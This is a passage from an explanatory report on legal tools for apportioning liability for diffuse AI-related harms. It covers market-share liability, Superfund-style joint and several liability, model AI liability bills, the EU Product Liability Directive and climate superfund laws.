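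The decision led to many lawsuits, but the first trials produced little money. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021) counts around 170 suits. Three of them went to trial in 2019 and ended in a $6 million judgment against three companies. A federal appeals court reversed it in April 2021, clearing one company and ordering new trials for the other two. The Wisconsin State Law Library's *Risk Contribution* (2014), a standard jury instruction, applies only to suits begun before February 2011. For later suits, a statute the state legislature passed that year requires claimants to show, among other things, that the product was chemically and physically identical, and to sue companies that together made at least 80 percent of it.

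The MTBE cases went better for claimants. Refiners added MTBE to gasoline to make it burn more cleanly, and the MTBE leaked from storage tanks into wells. Gasoline from many refiners had mixed in the same pipelines and tanks, so nobody could tell whose gasoline had reached a given well. A federal judge in New York let market-share claims go ahead in 2001. In 2005, in another ruling in *In re MTBE*, the same court described a version of the rule for mixed products. If many suppliers' gasoline was completely blended when it did the damage, each supplier's product counts as a cause, and each supplier pays according to its market share.

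New Hampshire won the largest of these cases, *State v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* A jury found in 2013 that cleaning up the state's water would cost about $817 million and that ExxonMobil's share of the gasoline market was 28.94 percent, so the company owed about $236 million. The state's highest court upheld the award in 2015.

### Weighting the shares by risk

Rostron would drop the requirement of equal risk and adjust the shares when risks differ. If company *i* has market share *s*ᵢ and each unit of its product carries risk *r*ᵢ, the adjusted share is

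*s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ)

Suppose one company sells 60 percent of a vaccine and another sells 40 percent, but the second company's version is three times as likely to cause a certain injury. Multiplying market share by relative risk gives the first company a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the first pays a third of the damages and the second pays two-thirds.

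The risk figures could come from product tests, as with vaccines, or from experts, as with brake pads. For guns, Rostron suggests doing without market shares. If investigators can trace some of the guns used in crimes to their makers, a court could divide liability for untraceable injuries in the same proportions. Courts have resisted this. Rostron had represented claimants or their supporters in several of the gun cases, so he was not neutral, but he admits that his method can't help people who were exposed to many different hazardous products, were injured by a product of unknown age, or don't know whether the product caused their injury at all.

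### Lior's case for using the rule on AI

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI well. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a claimant could cover a substantial share of the market by suing a handful of them. Their systems use similar methods, and the companies learn from one another's products. Some of the damage, such as harm from AI-assisted gene editing, may also take years to appear, as DES injuries did. The rule might also encourage companies to keep track of the products they release.

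The point about delay is probably the strongest. AI logs can disappear much faster than pharmacy records did, and a victim who discovers an injury ten years from now will have little chance of learning which version of which model was involved. The point about concentration holds for developers but not for operators, who number in the thousands, and it doesn't cover free models that people run on their own computers.

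Whether the rule would encourage record-keeping depends on which state's version a court adopted. Under California's version, a developer could avoid liability by using good logs to prove that it wasn't involved, but New York's version doesn't allow that defense. Washington's version would give developers the strongest reason to keep logs, since a company without them may have to pay damages that the available evidence doesn't assign to any developer.

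Similar training methods are a weak substitute for equal risk, because two developers can train models in much the same way and still end up with models that differ greatly in how readily they will write a scam. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend market-share liability beyond DES and have usually asked whether the product was identical.

### Choosing a measure of the market

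The measure was almost obvious for DES. The *Sindell* majority counted only sales for preventing miscarriage, because only those could have harmed the daughters, although doctors also prescribed the drug for other conditions. For AI, a court should likewise count the activity, in the place and period of the harm, that could have caused that kind of harm. No one measure passes this test for every harm, whether it is revenue, users, traffic, computing power or tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text).

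| Harm | Most suitable measure | Measures likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded website | Requests during the overload, weighted by the capacity each one used | Revenue and users, because one customer may run thousands of agents |
| Higher electricity prices | Each firm's part of the demand forecast that set the price | Worldwide computing power |
| Prices raised by agents | Value of sales that the agents priced in that market | Tokens, because a few digits can set the rent for a whole building |
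| False or fake text | Published items of that type, weighted by how many people saw them | Total tokens, which include code and private notes |

Electricity shows how much the boundaries of the market matter. A developer might own a third of the world's AI computing power but have almost none of it in the area that PJM serves. Dividing liability by metered use inside that area would be better, but unbuilt data centers accounted for nearly all of data centers' effect on the December 2025 auction, and firms that had announced projects but not yet used any electricity would pay nothing. A court would have to divide the cost according to PJM's forecast, and then decide what to do about a firm whose project PJM had included by mistake.

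In a price case, the victim usually knows who charged her. A tenant can name her landlord, but she can't show how much other landlords' agents held up the general level of rents. Dividing liability by the value of rents works well for landlords, because they collected the overcharge in roughly that proportion, but it's less suitable for the agents' developers, who may have earned only a flat monthly fee.

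For fake reviews, Rostron's method for guns may be better than any measure of size. Suppose a review site finds 5,000 fakes, and a subpoena identifies the models behind 500 of them. Developer A's model wrote 300 and Developer B's wrote 200, so A would pay 60 percent of the damages and B 40 percent. This is fair only if the 500 resemble the rest, and they may not. Careful fraudsters could run a free model on their own machines, which leaves no customer account to find. A and B would then pay for reviews that neither of their models wrote.

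### Models differ in risk

Suppose that Developer A's model produces 70 percent of all short reviews, real and fake, and Developer B's produces the other 30 percent. A's filter blocks nine out of ten requests for fakes, while B has no filter. If fraudsters approach the two models in the same proportions as honest customers, A's model produces 7 fakes for every 30 from B's. A is then responsible for about 19 percent of the fakes but would pay 70 percent of the damages under a division by market share. If the damages were $10 million, A would pay $7 million rather than $1.9 million. Each fake that A's filter blocks would lower the total damages, but A would get 70 percent of the saving only because of its market share, and B would get the other 30 percent without having done anything.

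Weighting by risk corrects this if someone can measure the risks. The formula for DES stayed the same for decades, but a developer may change its model several times a year, so a test of the current version may be weak evidence about the version that wrote the reviews. The risk also depends on the operator. The same model can be harmless in a recipe app and damaging when a firm instructs it to praise its clients' restaurants under two hundred names.

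That raises the question of whose market to measure, which the DES courts mostly avoided. A claimant might seek damages from developers in proportion to the text their models produced and from operators in proportion to the reviews they posted. If each group paid 100 percent of the damages, the victim would recover twice. A judge would first have to divide the damages between the two groups, and market shares can't help with that. The factors listed in *Collins* could help, since a jury may consider who tested the system, who knew about the danger and who carried on regardless. But the New York judges fairly objected that this approach requires a new, open-ended judgment about every defendant in every case, which would be a great deal of work with four hundred defendants.

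### When everyone contributed

Market-share liability divides responsibility by sales when the source of the harm is unknown. If the logs of the website outage are complete, they identify every source. The outage is closer to the mixed gasoline in the MTBE cases than to a DES pill, because every contribution was present when the damage occurred.

Shares are still useful here, but they now divide a harm among its contributors, which changes the arguments about them. Richardson's objection largely disappears, because no company pays for an injury it didn't help cause. A court could apply the rule to a single outage, since it no longer needs a thousand cases for its errors to average out. New York's refusal to release innocent companies would make little sense, because a company whose agents were switched off that afternoon added nothing to the load. There is also little reason to require a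 substantial share of the market when the defendants are known to have been involved.

Proving fault is still a problem, as it was under every other rule. When harm occurs only above a threshold, dividing damages by volume also fails to measure what each agent's absence would have changed. If four agents each request 6 units from the earlier example's server, which can handle 20, and a fifth requests 1, the total is 25. The small agent's share of the damages is 4 percent, although the server would have been overloaded at 24 units without it. Each large agent's share is 24 percent, although removing any one of them would have left 19 units and prevented the overload. Volume is still a reasonable convention for sharing the cost, and it rewards any company that cuts its requests.

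The victims may also recover only part of their loss, even when the court knows exactly where the whole load came from. Suppose the programmers prove that the outage cost them $15 million, and that the companies they can find, sue and collect from sent 60 percent of the weighted requests. If each company pays only its own share, as in California and New York, the programmers receive $9 million and bear the other $6 million themselves.

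## Making each contributor liable for the whole

Joint and several liability would shift the missing $6 million from the programmers to the companies they can find. Any one of those companies could have to pay the full $15 million.

The best-known use of this rule for harms with many contributors is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), a US law on contaminated land usually called Superfund. Congress passed it after the discovery of toxic waste at places such as Love Canal in New York. Congress made liability broad so that taxpayers, who had no part in the contamination, would not bear the cost, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Ordinary lawsuits were doing little about contaminated land. Moffa (2023)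 notes in *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability* that such suits were rare before 1980, and that legal costs could have far exceeded the cost of the cleanup.

CERCLA covers cleanup costs, damage to natural resources and public health studies. A neighbor who falls ill still has to bring an ordinary lawsuit for compensation. The closest equivalents for AI are therefore repair costs, such as those of a review site removing fake reviews or a website owner restoring a crashed database.

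### Who is liable under Superfund

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order the responsible parties to clean up a site, or it can do the work itself and sue them for the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), listed the four groups that the statute makes liable:

- the present owner and operator of the site
- anyone who owned or operated it when the dumping took place
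- anyone who arranged for their hazardous waste to go there, typically a factory
- any transporter who chose the site

Liability is strict, so a company in one of these groups is liable however careful it was. According to the statute's text on Justia, the company escapes liability only by proving that an act of God, an act of war or an unrelated third party was the sole cause. Courts have also applied the law retroactively, so a factory that lawfully sent drums to a dump in 1965 could receive a bill for them twenty years later.

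A legislature could copy this structure by holding liable every company whose agents were using a service while it was overloaded. The claimant would not have to prove that any company was careless, or that the service would have survived without that company's agents. Judges are unlikely to go this far by themselves. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges consider AI socially useful.

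Retroactive liability would be harder to justify for AI, because a new rule cannot change how careful anyone was in the past. Its defenders can reply that someone has to pay for the repair, and that the companies at least profited from the activity.

### Dividing the harm in *Burlington Northern*

CERCLA does not specify whether liability is joint and several. In 1983 Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, ruled in the *Chem-Dyne* case that Congress had left the question to the general principles of tort law, and the federal appeals courts agreed. A defendant is liable for the whole cleanup unless it proves a reasonable basis for determining its own contribution. It can therefore owe the full cost if the harm is indivisible or its evidence is too weak.

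*Burlington Northern* shows how rough a reasonable basis can be. In 1960 Brown & Bryant began selling farm chemicals from a 3.8-acre site in Arvin, California. In 1975 the company expanded onto 0.9 acres that it leased from two railroads. Over 28 years, its chemicals leaked into the soil and groundwater. The company was insolvent by 1989, and the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998. The governments sued the railroads and Shell, which had supplied some of the pesticides.

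Neither side helped the trial judge divide the cost. The railroads denied all responsibility, and the governments would not accept that the harm might be divisible. The judge worked out the railroads' share from three figures.

- The railroads' land made up 19 percent of the site.
- Brown & Bryant had leased it for 13 years, or 45 percent of the time it was in business.
- Only two of the three main chemicals had contaminated that land badly enough to need cleaning up, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of such contamination across the whole site.

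Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.056, or about 6 percent. The judge then raised the result by half, to 9 percent, to allow for errors in the calculation.

The Ninth Circuit agreed that the harm could be divided in principle, but it thought the trial judge lacked the information to do so. Nobody had recorded how much leaked on each piece of land, or how fast the site was leaking before 1975. Neither the size of a plot nor the length of a lease reliably measures harm, and a party's share of the chemicals may differ from its share of the damage. The appeals judges also took the 50 percent margin as a sign that the trial judge was relying on estimates. They made the railroads and Shell each liable for the full cost.

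The Supreme Court restored the 9 percent. It accepted land and time as a reasonable starting point because other evidence supported the result. Most of the pollution was in an unlined pond and drainage pit at the far end of the site, and spills on the railroads' land had contributed at most 10 percent of the total. The Court found less support for the two-thirds figure, but any mistake in it was harmless because cutting the share by a third and then raising it by half returns it to the about 9 percent that land and time alone give.

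Multiplying land by time assumes that every acre leaked at the same rate in every year, which was certainly wrong in Arvin. The error was tolerable because the 10 percent ceiling came from separate evidence about where the spills occurred. An AI company that wanted to limit its liability could similarly multiply its share of the agents on a service by the fraction of the outage during which its agents were running, then check the result against the service owner's request log.

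That works well for an additive harm such as a bandwidth bill but is less convincing for a threshold harm such as an outage. A strict judge would call the outage indivisible, hold every company liable for the whole, and leave the companies to argue over the request counts among themselves.

Dividing liability can also be expensive for the public. The Supreme Court ruled that Shell was not liable, and Brown & Bryant had no money. That left the governments to pay 91 percent of the cost, or nearly $7.3 million of the first $8 million.

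Shell knew that some pesticide spilled during deliveries, but eight of the nine justices held that a company "arranges" for disposal only if it intends it. Shell had tried to reduce spills by handing out safety manuals and offering discounts to distributors that improved their equipment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because Shell had required its distributors to store the pesticide in bulk and had specified the equipment for transferring it, which made spills inevitable. A developer that merely knows its customers' agents sometimes overload websites is in much the same position as Shell. If it also sets those agents to resend every failed request a second later, Ginsburg's argument for liability becomes much stronger.

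### Sharing the bill afterwards

When a defendant that has paid for the whole cleanup seeks contribution from the other liable parties, the judge may divide the cost according to whatever fairness considerations seem appropriate. The Supreme Court stressed that these considerations play no role earlier, when a defendant is trying to show that the harm is divisible.

Many judges begin with the "Gore factors", named after Al Gore, who proposed them as a congressman in 1980. The House of Representatives approved them, but Congress left them out of the final law, so judges are free to use some and ignore others. There are six:

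- whether the party can distinguish its waste from everyone else's
- how much waste there was
- how toxic it was
- how involved the party was in producing, moving, treating, storing or dumping it
- how much care the party took
- how far it cooperated with the authorities

These factors carry over to the overloaded website fairly easily. The amount of waste becomes the number of requests, and toxicity becomes the load each request put on the database. The three companies that ignored the owner's warning would pay more because they took less care. A company that stopped its agents when the owner asked, and handed over its logs, would pay less. The programmers would already have their money and would not need to take part in the dispute.

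Judges in Superfund cases can divide an insolvent contributor's share, called an orphan share, among the solvent parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in a California case outside Superfund. Two solvent defendants had 10 and 40 percent of the fault, and the rest belonged to defendants who could not pay. The court divided the damages between the two in the same one-to-four ratio, so they paid 20 and 80 percent. If no solvent party remains at a Superfund site, the government can pay from a trust fund, which Congress has financed partly through taxes on industry.

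Small contributors need some protection from liability for the whole. Since 1986, the EPA has been able to offer an early settlement to a party whose waste was minor in both amount and toxicity. The party usually pays its estimated share plus a premium in case the cleanup costs more than expected. In return, the EPA normally promises not to sue the party again, and the other parties cannot bring contribution claims against it. Its payment reduces what the others owe, but they have to cover the difference if it paid too little. In 2002, Congress exempted most parties that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid waste to a site.

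Early settlements would suit an outage in which ten companies sent nearly all the traffic and 390 sent the rest. The 390 could each pay a modest sum within months and leave the case. If all 400 sent the same amount, the authorities could still offer to release each company in return for its own share plus a premium, but that would in effect be several liability.

### The case for the rule and its costs

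The main argument for joint and several liability is that victims recover in full as long as one contributor can pay. They need to find only that one, who then has a strong reason to look for the others. At a waste dump, defendants are often better at finding other contributors than the government is, because they know which haulers they used and who else used those haulers. The argument is weaker for a shared website, because a company knows what its own agents sent, but only the website's owner can see everyone else's traffic.

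One objection is that a small contributor may have to pay for large ones that have disappeared. Superfund also led to a great deal of litigation. In 1992, researchers at RAND, a research institute, found that insurers had spent 88 percent of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs, much of it in disputes with their own customers over whether old policies covered pollution. For very large industrial firms, the figure was 21 percent. At 18 sites that RAND examined the following year, companies had spent about 32 percent of their spending on these costs. The shares probably fell as construction went ahead, because legal work tends to come first.

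Cleanups were also slow. The General Accounting Office reported in 1997 that cleanups finished in 1996 had taken an average of 10.6 years after the site joined the national priority list, compared with 3.9 years for those finished between 1986 and 1989. The liability rule is only part of the explanation, because the easiest sites were likely finished first and polluted groundwater takes many years to treat no matter who pays.

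Critics also worry that the rule discourages useful activity. The best evidence may be the exceptions Congress has added. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress protected some lenders in 1996 and exempted many suppliers of recyclable scrap in 1999, partly out of concern that the threat of liability was deterring recycling. In 2002, Congress protected buyers of contaminated land who might otherwise have been afraid to redevelop it. These exceptions don't show how much activity the law prevented, but legislators evidently thought the problem was real.

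A startup whose agents make up a tiny part of the traffic on a shared service would face a similar risk. It could not easily estimate its worst case, because that would depend on how many of the other companies using the service went bankrupt. An insurer would have the same difficulty and would charge more because of it. Large companies could absorb the risk more easily, so the rule might protect them from competition.

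The startup also could do little to reduce the danger. A factory could choose a well-run dump, but a company that uses a popular website cannot control who else uses it. Joint liability makes more sense for firms that can restrain others. A developer whose model runs three hundred companies' agents can limit how often all of them retry a failed request, which no single one of those companies could do.

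### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that puts joint liability on developers. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a 2026 model bill for US states. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. They would be strictly liable for harm that meets any of four conditions:

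- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill makes liability joint and several among developers in the "chain of development", meaning those whose work on a model, or on an earlier version of it, contributed to the harm. Suppose Company A publishes a model, Company B trains it further, and B's version causes 120 deaths. If both companies meet the bill's definition, the victims can collect full damages from either one. The company that pays can then claim contribution from the other, based on how much each company's work contributed to the harm and how close that work was to it. Hospitals and other businesses that only used the model are exempt from the bill, but ordinary law still applies to them.

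The bill does cover one kind of diffuse harm, because it adds up deaths and injuries from one developer's models over twelve months, even when no single incident is large. If a developer's medical assistant contributes to one or two deaths at each of ninety clinics, the total can pass 100, and the developer is then liable for all of them.

The bill doesn't add up deaths across competing developers. Suppose three competitors sell similar assistants, and each one's product causes 60 deaths in a year. The total is 180, but no developer reaches the bill's threshold of 100, so none is liable under it. The same deaths would meet the threshold if one company had made all three products. The bill treats companies under common management as one, so a developer could not escape liability simply by splitting itself up.

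The conditions for infrastructure and property damage contain no single-developer requirement, so a claimant could try to use them for harm that several rivals cause together, such as an overloaded power grid. But the definition begins with harm "caused by an AI model", and the bill offers no substitute for the but-for test, so each developer could still argue that the grid would have failed without its model. Even if that argument failed, joint liability would apply only within each model's own chain.

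A legislature could close the gap by adding up the harm from rival developers to decide whether the total is catastrophic, then making each developer pay only for its own part. Joint liability would go much further, since each developer would in effect insure its competitors.

The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms but requires proof that the model was defective. It extends joint liability to companies that distribute or use the model and whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm. This joint liability still covers only one model's supply chain, so it doesn't extend to rivals acting in parallel. Two other provisions may be more useful for diffuse harms. A court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether the companies involved had limited how fast it could send requests. Developers would also have to keep logs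 of the model's behavior for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

### Whether jurors would bend the facts

Under joint liability, a jury that finds a rich company 1 percent at fault can make it pay everyone's share of the damages, so jurors who feel sorry for a victim might invent that 1 percent. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors do this. They also tested where blame goes when people want to blame the AI itself.

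The researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data. Participants first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned rules for turning fault into payments and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed who would owe what. A randomly chosen third saw only rules under which payments change smoothly with fault. The others saw one rule with a sudden jump in payments, such as joint and several liability.

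About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, the deploying company did not receive all of it in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. That figure would include any participant who simply scaled up everyone's share. In 27 percent of responses, however, the company received less than its proportional share, and the victim or the user received more.

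Learning about joint liability raised the share of responses that found the company at least 1 percent at fault by only an estimated 0.6 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Taken together, the four rules under which liability jumps at a threshold of fault shifted responses in the victim's favor by 3.9 points. The few participants who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned money. In another case, one of them raised the company's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent, the level that triggered a modified version of joint liability, and explained the change by assuming something about the company's promises that the case didn't state.

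Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint liability on companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The study gives this some support, but the participants never deliberated as a group, and nobody told them whether the user could afford to pay. A real jury that guessed the user was penniless might be more tempted to blame the company. Each case also had only one company and one user. In a case over the website outage, jurors who blamed the AI agents less might instead blame the website's owner for providing too little capacity. Joint liability would not help the owner then, because it protects a victim from insolvent defendants but doesn't cover any fault jurors assign to the victim.

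State laws offer examples both for and against joint liability. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases, but Nevada keeps joint liability for toxic spills and Oregon keeps it for certain pollution cases. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, by contrast, divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to how much each was to blame.

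### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union law already makes companies jointly and severally liable when several are responsible for the same damage from a defective AI product, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and its maker can be liable without having been careless. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either one if it is likely and the technology makes proof too difficult. National law governs how the liable companies can claim contributions from one another, although a company may have agreed by contract not to claim against a small software supplier.

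The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text set the date a day later, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them, which can happen through a software update or an AI system's continued learning. Countries must write the rules into national law by December 9, and some will be late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

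The greater problem for diffuse harms is the limited range of damage that qualifies. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss does not qualify by itself.

That leaves out most of the harms discussed so far. The tenants who pay higher rents, the households that pay higher electricity bills, and the programmers who waited three hours for their tests have lost only money. The website's owner is also left out because it is a company. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the spread of false articles would not qualify in itself, though someone with a recognized psychological injury might try to blame the AI system that wrote them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026)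 likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable under these rules if the agent harms people, but not if it loses customers' money.

Suppose, as in the example at the start, that monitors, pumps and ventilators from several manufacturers jam a hospital's wireless channel, and a patient is injured when an alarm fails to arrive. A court deciding whether each device was defective must consider how it would foreseeably interact with the others. If two or more were defective and caused the injury, the patient could recover full damages from any one of their manufacturers, even if those companies had never dealt with one another. In this respect the directive goes further than the ARCH Act. If all the manufacturers were insolvent, the country could pay the patient from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money, but the directive does not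 require it to set one up.

Other laws, mostly national ones, still govern financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) and argued for a new attempt. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

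## Charging an industry through a fund or levy

Joint liability still requires a victim to sue and a judge to decide the case. A legislature can bypass both by passing a statute that names the contributors, sets a formula for their shares and requires them to pay. Vermont and New York passed such laws in 2024 to make fossil fuel companies help pay for the effects of climate change. People call these climate superfund laws, after CERCLA's nickname, Superfund.

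Ordinary climate lawsuits had gone badly. *Future of Climate Superfund Laws* describes one that failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the defendants' own emissions had directly caused their harm. The new climate superfund laws avoid that question by basing each company's payment on its emissions.

### The Vermont and New York formulas

The Vermont Legislature's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* applies to companies that extracted fossil fuel or refined crude oil at any time from 1995 through 2024. A company is strictly liable, as under CERCLA, if its fuel produced more than one billion metric tons of greenhouse gases in that period and the company has enough connection with Vermont for the US Constitution to permit the charge.

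Most of these gases came from customers who burned the fuel. To count them, the state multiplies the volume of fuel by standard EPA emission factors. Each company then owes

*D*ᵢ = *C* × *e*ᵢ / *E*

where *C* is the state treasurer's estimate of what the emissions have cost Vermont and will cost it, *e*ᵢ is the company's emissions, and *E* is total emissions. If *C* were $2 billion, a company with 4 percent of the emissions would owe $80 million. It could pay at once, or pay 20 percent first and the rest in eight yearly installments of 10 percent.

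An oil producer and a refiner may both handle the same barrel, so a refiner can ask for a smaller charge if the state has already charged the producer for that oil. A company that owns at least 10 percent of another also takes on a share of the other's emissions equal to its stake. A law on AI would need similar provisions, because a developer and an operator can both count the same output, and large technology companies own minority stakes in developers.

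New York's law follows the same plan but sets the total differently.

| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Covered period | 1995–2024 | 2000–2024 |
| Threshold | Over 1 billion metric tons | Over 1 billion tons |
| Sum sought | The treasurer's estimate | $75 billion, set in the statute |
| Total used to calculate shares | Apparently all fossil fuel emissions in the period | Emissions of the companies that must pay |

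The rule in the last row determines who covers the share of a producer that is too small to charge or beyond the state's reach. Vermont appears to cover that share itself, while New York spreads it over the companies that pay. Suppose a legislature applied each formula to the $15 million website outage, and only ten companies, accounting for 80 percent of the traffic, exceeded its threshold. Vermont's formula would raise $12 million, and New York's would raise the full $15 million.

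In a 2023 memorandum, the sponsors of New York's law estimated what some companies would owe. According to *West Virginia v. James*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, they attributed 4.328 billion tons to the coal company Alpha and estimated that it would owe $68 million a year. Green Energy Times' *New York Joins Vermont with Climate Change Superfund Bill* (2025) lists sponsors' figures, including $644 million for Saudi Aramco and $222 million for ExxonMobil, which also appear to be annual.

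New York planned to collect $3 billion a year for 25 years. Alpha's bill is 2.3 percent of that, which implies that all the paying companies together produced about 190 billion tons, or roughly 30 percent of the world's fossil fuel emissions in those years. They would pay the whole $75 billion even though they produced less than a third of the emissions. But the statute's estimate of the state's costs through 2050 is several hundred billion dollars, according to S&P Global. If the costs were $250 billion, the companies would pay 30 percent of them, which roughly matches their share of emissions.

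The money pays for public projects, such as bigger storm drains, stronger roads and cooling systems for schools. A family with a flooded basement gets no payment from the fund, though Vermont's law does not stop it from suing.

### The court challenges

West Virginia, 21 other states and business groups sued to challenge New York's law. On August 31, 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution, overrides it. The ruling stopped New York officials when they were only starting to work out who owed what.

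New York had argued that it was seeking compensation, not regulating emissions. Sannes disagreed because in 2021 a federal appeals court had treated New York City's claim for climate damages as a form of regulation. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that she found "very little daylight" between that claim and the new law. The state had a reasonable point, since no company can reduce its past emissions now, but a company that has been billed once may well change its plans to avoid another bill.

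Sannes also held that the federal government's control of foreign affairs would bar any charge on a foreign producer. A second federal court reached much the same conclusions on September 23 in a suit by the federal government, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. New York appealed both rulings on October 23.

A federal judge heard two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. The 2021 decision binds her too, unless she finds that it covers only lawsuits, not statutes.

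A case before the US Supreme Court could end all state efforts to charge fossil fuel companies for climate costs, according to Winters (2026) in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*. In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which the Court heard on October 5, Boulder, Colorado, seeks damages from oil companies in state court. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that most of the justices seemed skeptical of Boulder's case. Winters writes that the decision may not come until spring.

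The Clean Air Act would not block a levy on fake reviews or server traffic, though Congress could pass an AI law that did. But the business groups also argued that New York's law denied them due process, imposed an excessive fine and took their property, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *West Virginia v. James*. Sannes did not need to decide those points. They would come up again if a state charged AI companies for lawful activity worldwide from years earlier, as New York's law does with fossil fuel companies. A state that charged only for current activity within its borders would be less vulnerable to these arguments.

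### An AI superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes a similar law for AI. If cyberattacks increased over five years and investigators could trace a good part of the increase to AI, developers would repay some of the public money spent on recovery. Large companies that adopted AI quickly would help pay for the unemployment they caused. Frazier argues that this is justified because both groups knew the risks and could have moved more slowly.

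He expects the division to be easier than some people think because a few companies dominate the industry. In 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), some with more than 100 million monthly users.

When an industry has few companies, it is easier to decide whom to bill, but not much easier to decide how much each should pay. Oil companies can be compared because they have production records, and a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever company's fuel it came from. Even that comparison involves choices, such as the period over which to measure the warming from other gases. New York uses 20 years, which makes a ton of methane equal to about 80 tons of carbon dioxide. Over a century it would equal about 30, and gas producers would owe less.

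Nobody keeps an inventory of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they have no obvious unit for counting. A single user who gets working ransomware from a model can do more damage than a million users who get recipes. As with fake reviews, the big companies could also end up paying for harm caused by free models.

Frazier's unemployment example is harder still, because thousands of companies adopt AI. Suppose an insurer automates its claims department without firing anyone, cuts its prices and takes customers from a rival, which then lays off 500 people. A levy based on layoffs would charge the rival, which never used AI. A levy based on AI spending would correctly charge the insurer, but it would also charge a hospital that bought AI and hired more nurses.

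Frazier admits that it is a big assumption that attacks can be traced to AI, and "a big if" whether anyone can divide the bill fairly and accurately. His plan is more practical for the few AI harms that someone already measures, such as bandwidth use in gigabytes and electricity use in megawatts. For example, a state could bill crawlers' operators for the costs they impose on public archives, as long as it could identify the crawlers.

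### Charging while the harm is happening

A climate superfund bills companies decades after their emissions, when some have closed and the rest can no longer reduce what they owe. A charge on current activity avoids both problems. The economist Arthur Pigou made the classic case for such a charge in 1920. If a company pays for the harm that each extra unit of its activity does to others, it has a reason to stop when the harm exceeds the benefit.

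Some electric utilities already charge data centers roughly this way. When a data center asks for power, the utility may have to build lines and substations for it. If the data center uses less than it requested, or never opens, other customers pay for the unused equipment.

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. A new data center that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year start-up period. The developer must also show that it can afford the project, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels.

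AEP Ohio later said that data centers' requests for power had fallen from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Many of the withdrawn projects were probably speculative. This matters beyond Ohio because unbuilt data centers added so much to PJM's auction costs.

The tariff doesn't need to separate AI from other computing, since every data center pays for what it reserves. But AEP Ohio owns wires, not power plants, so the tariff covers only the cost of delivering electricity. A data center can pay for every line and substation it needs and still push up the auction price that households pay for generation. To correct that, regulators would have to charge data centers for the increase and refund the money to other customers. They could take the total from the market monitor's recalculations, though the companies would dispute the monitor's assumptions.

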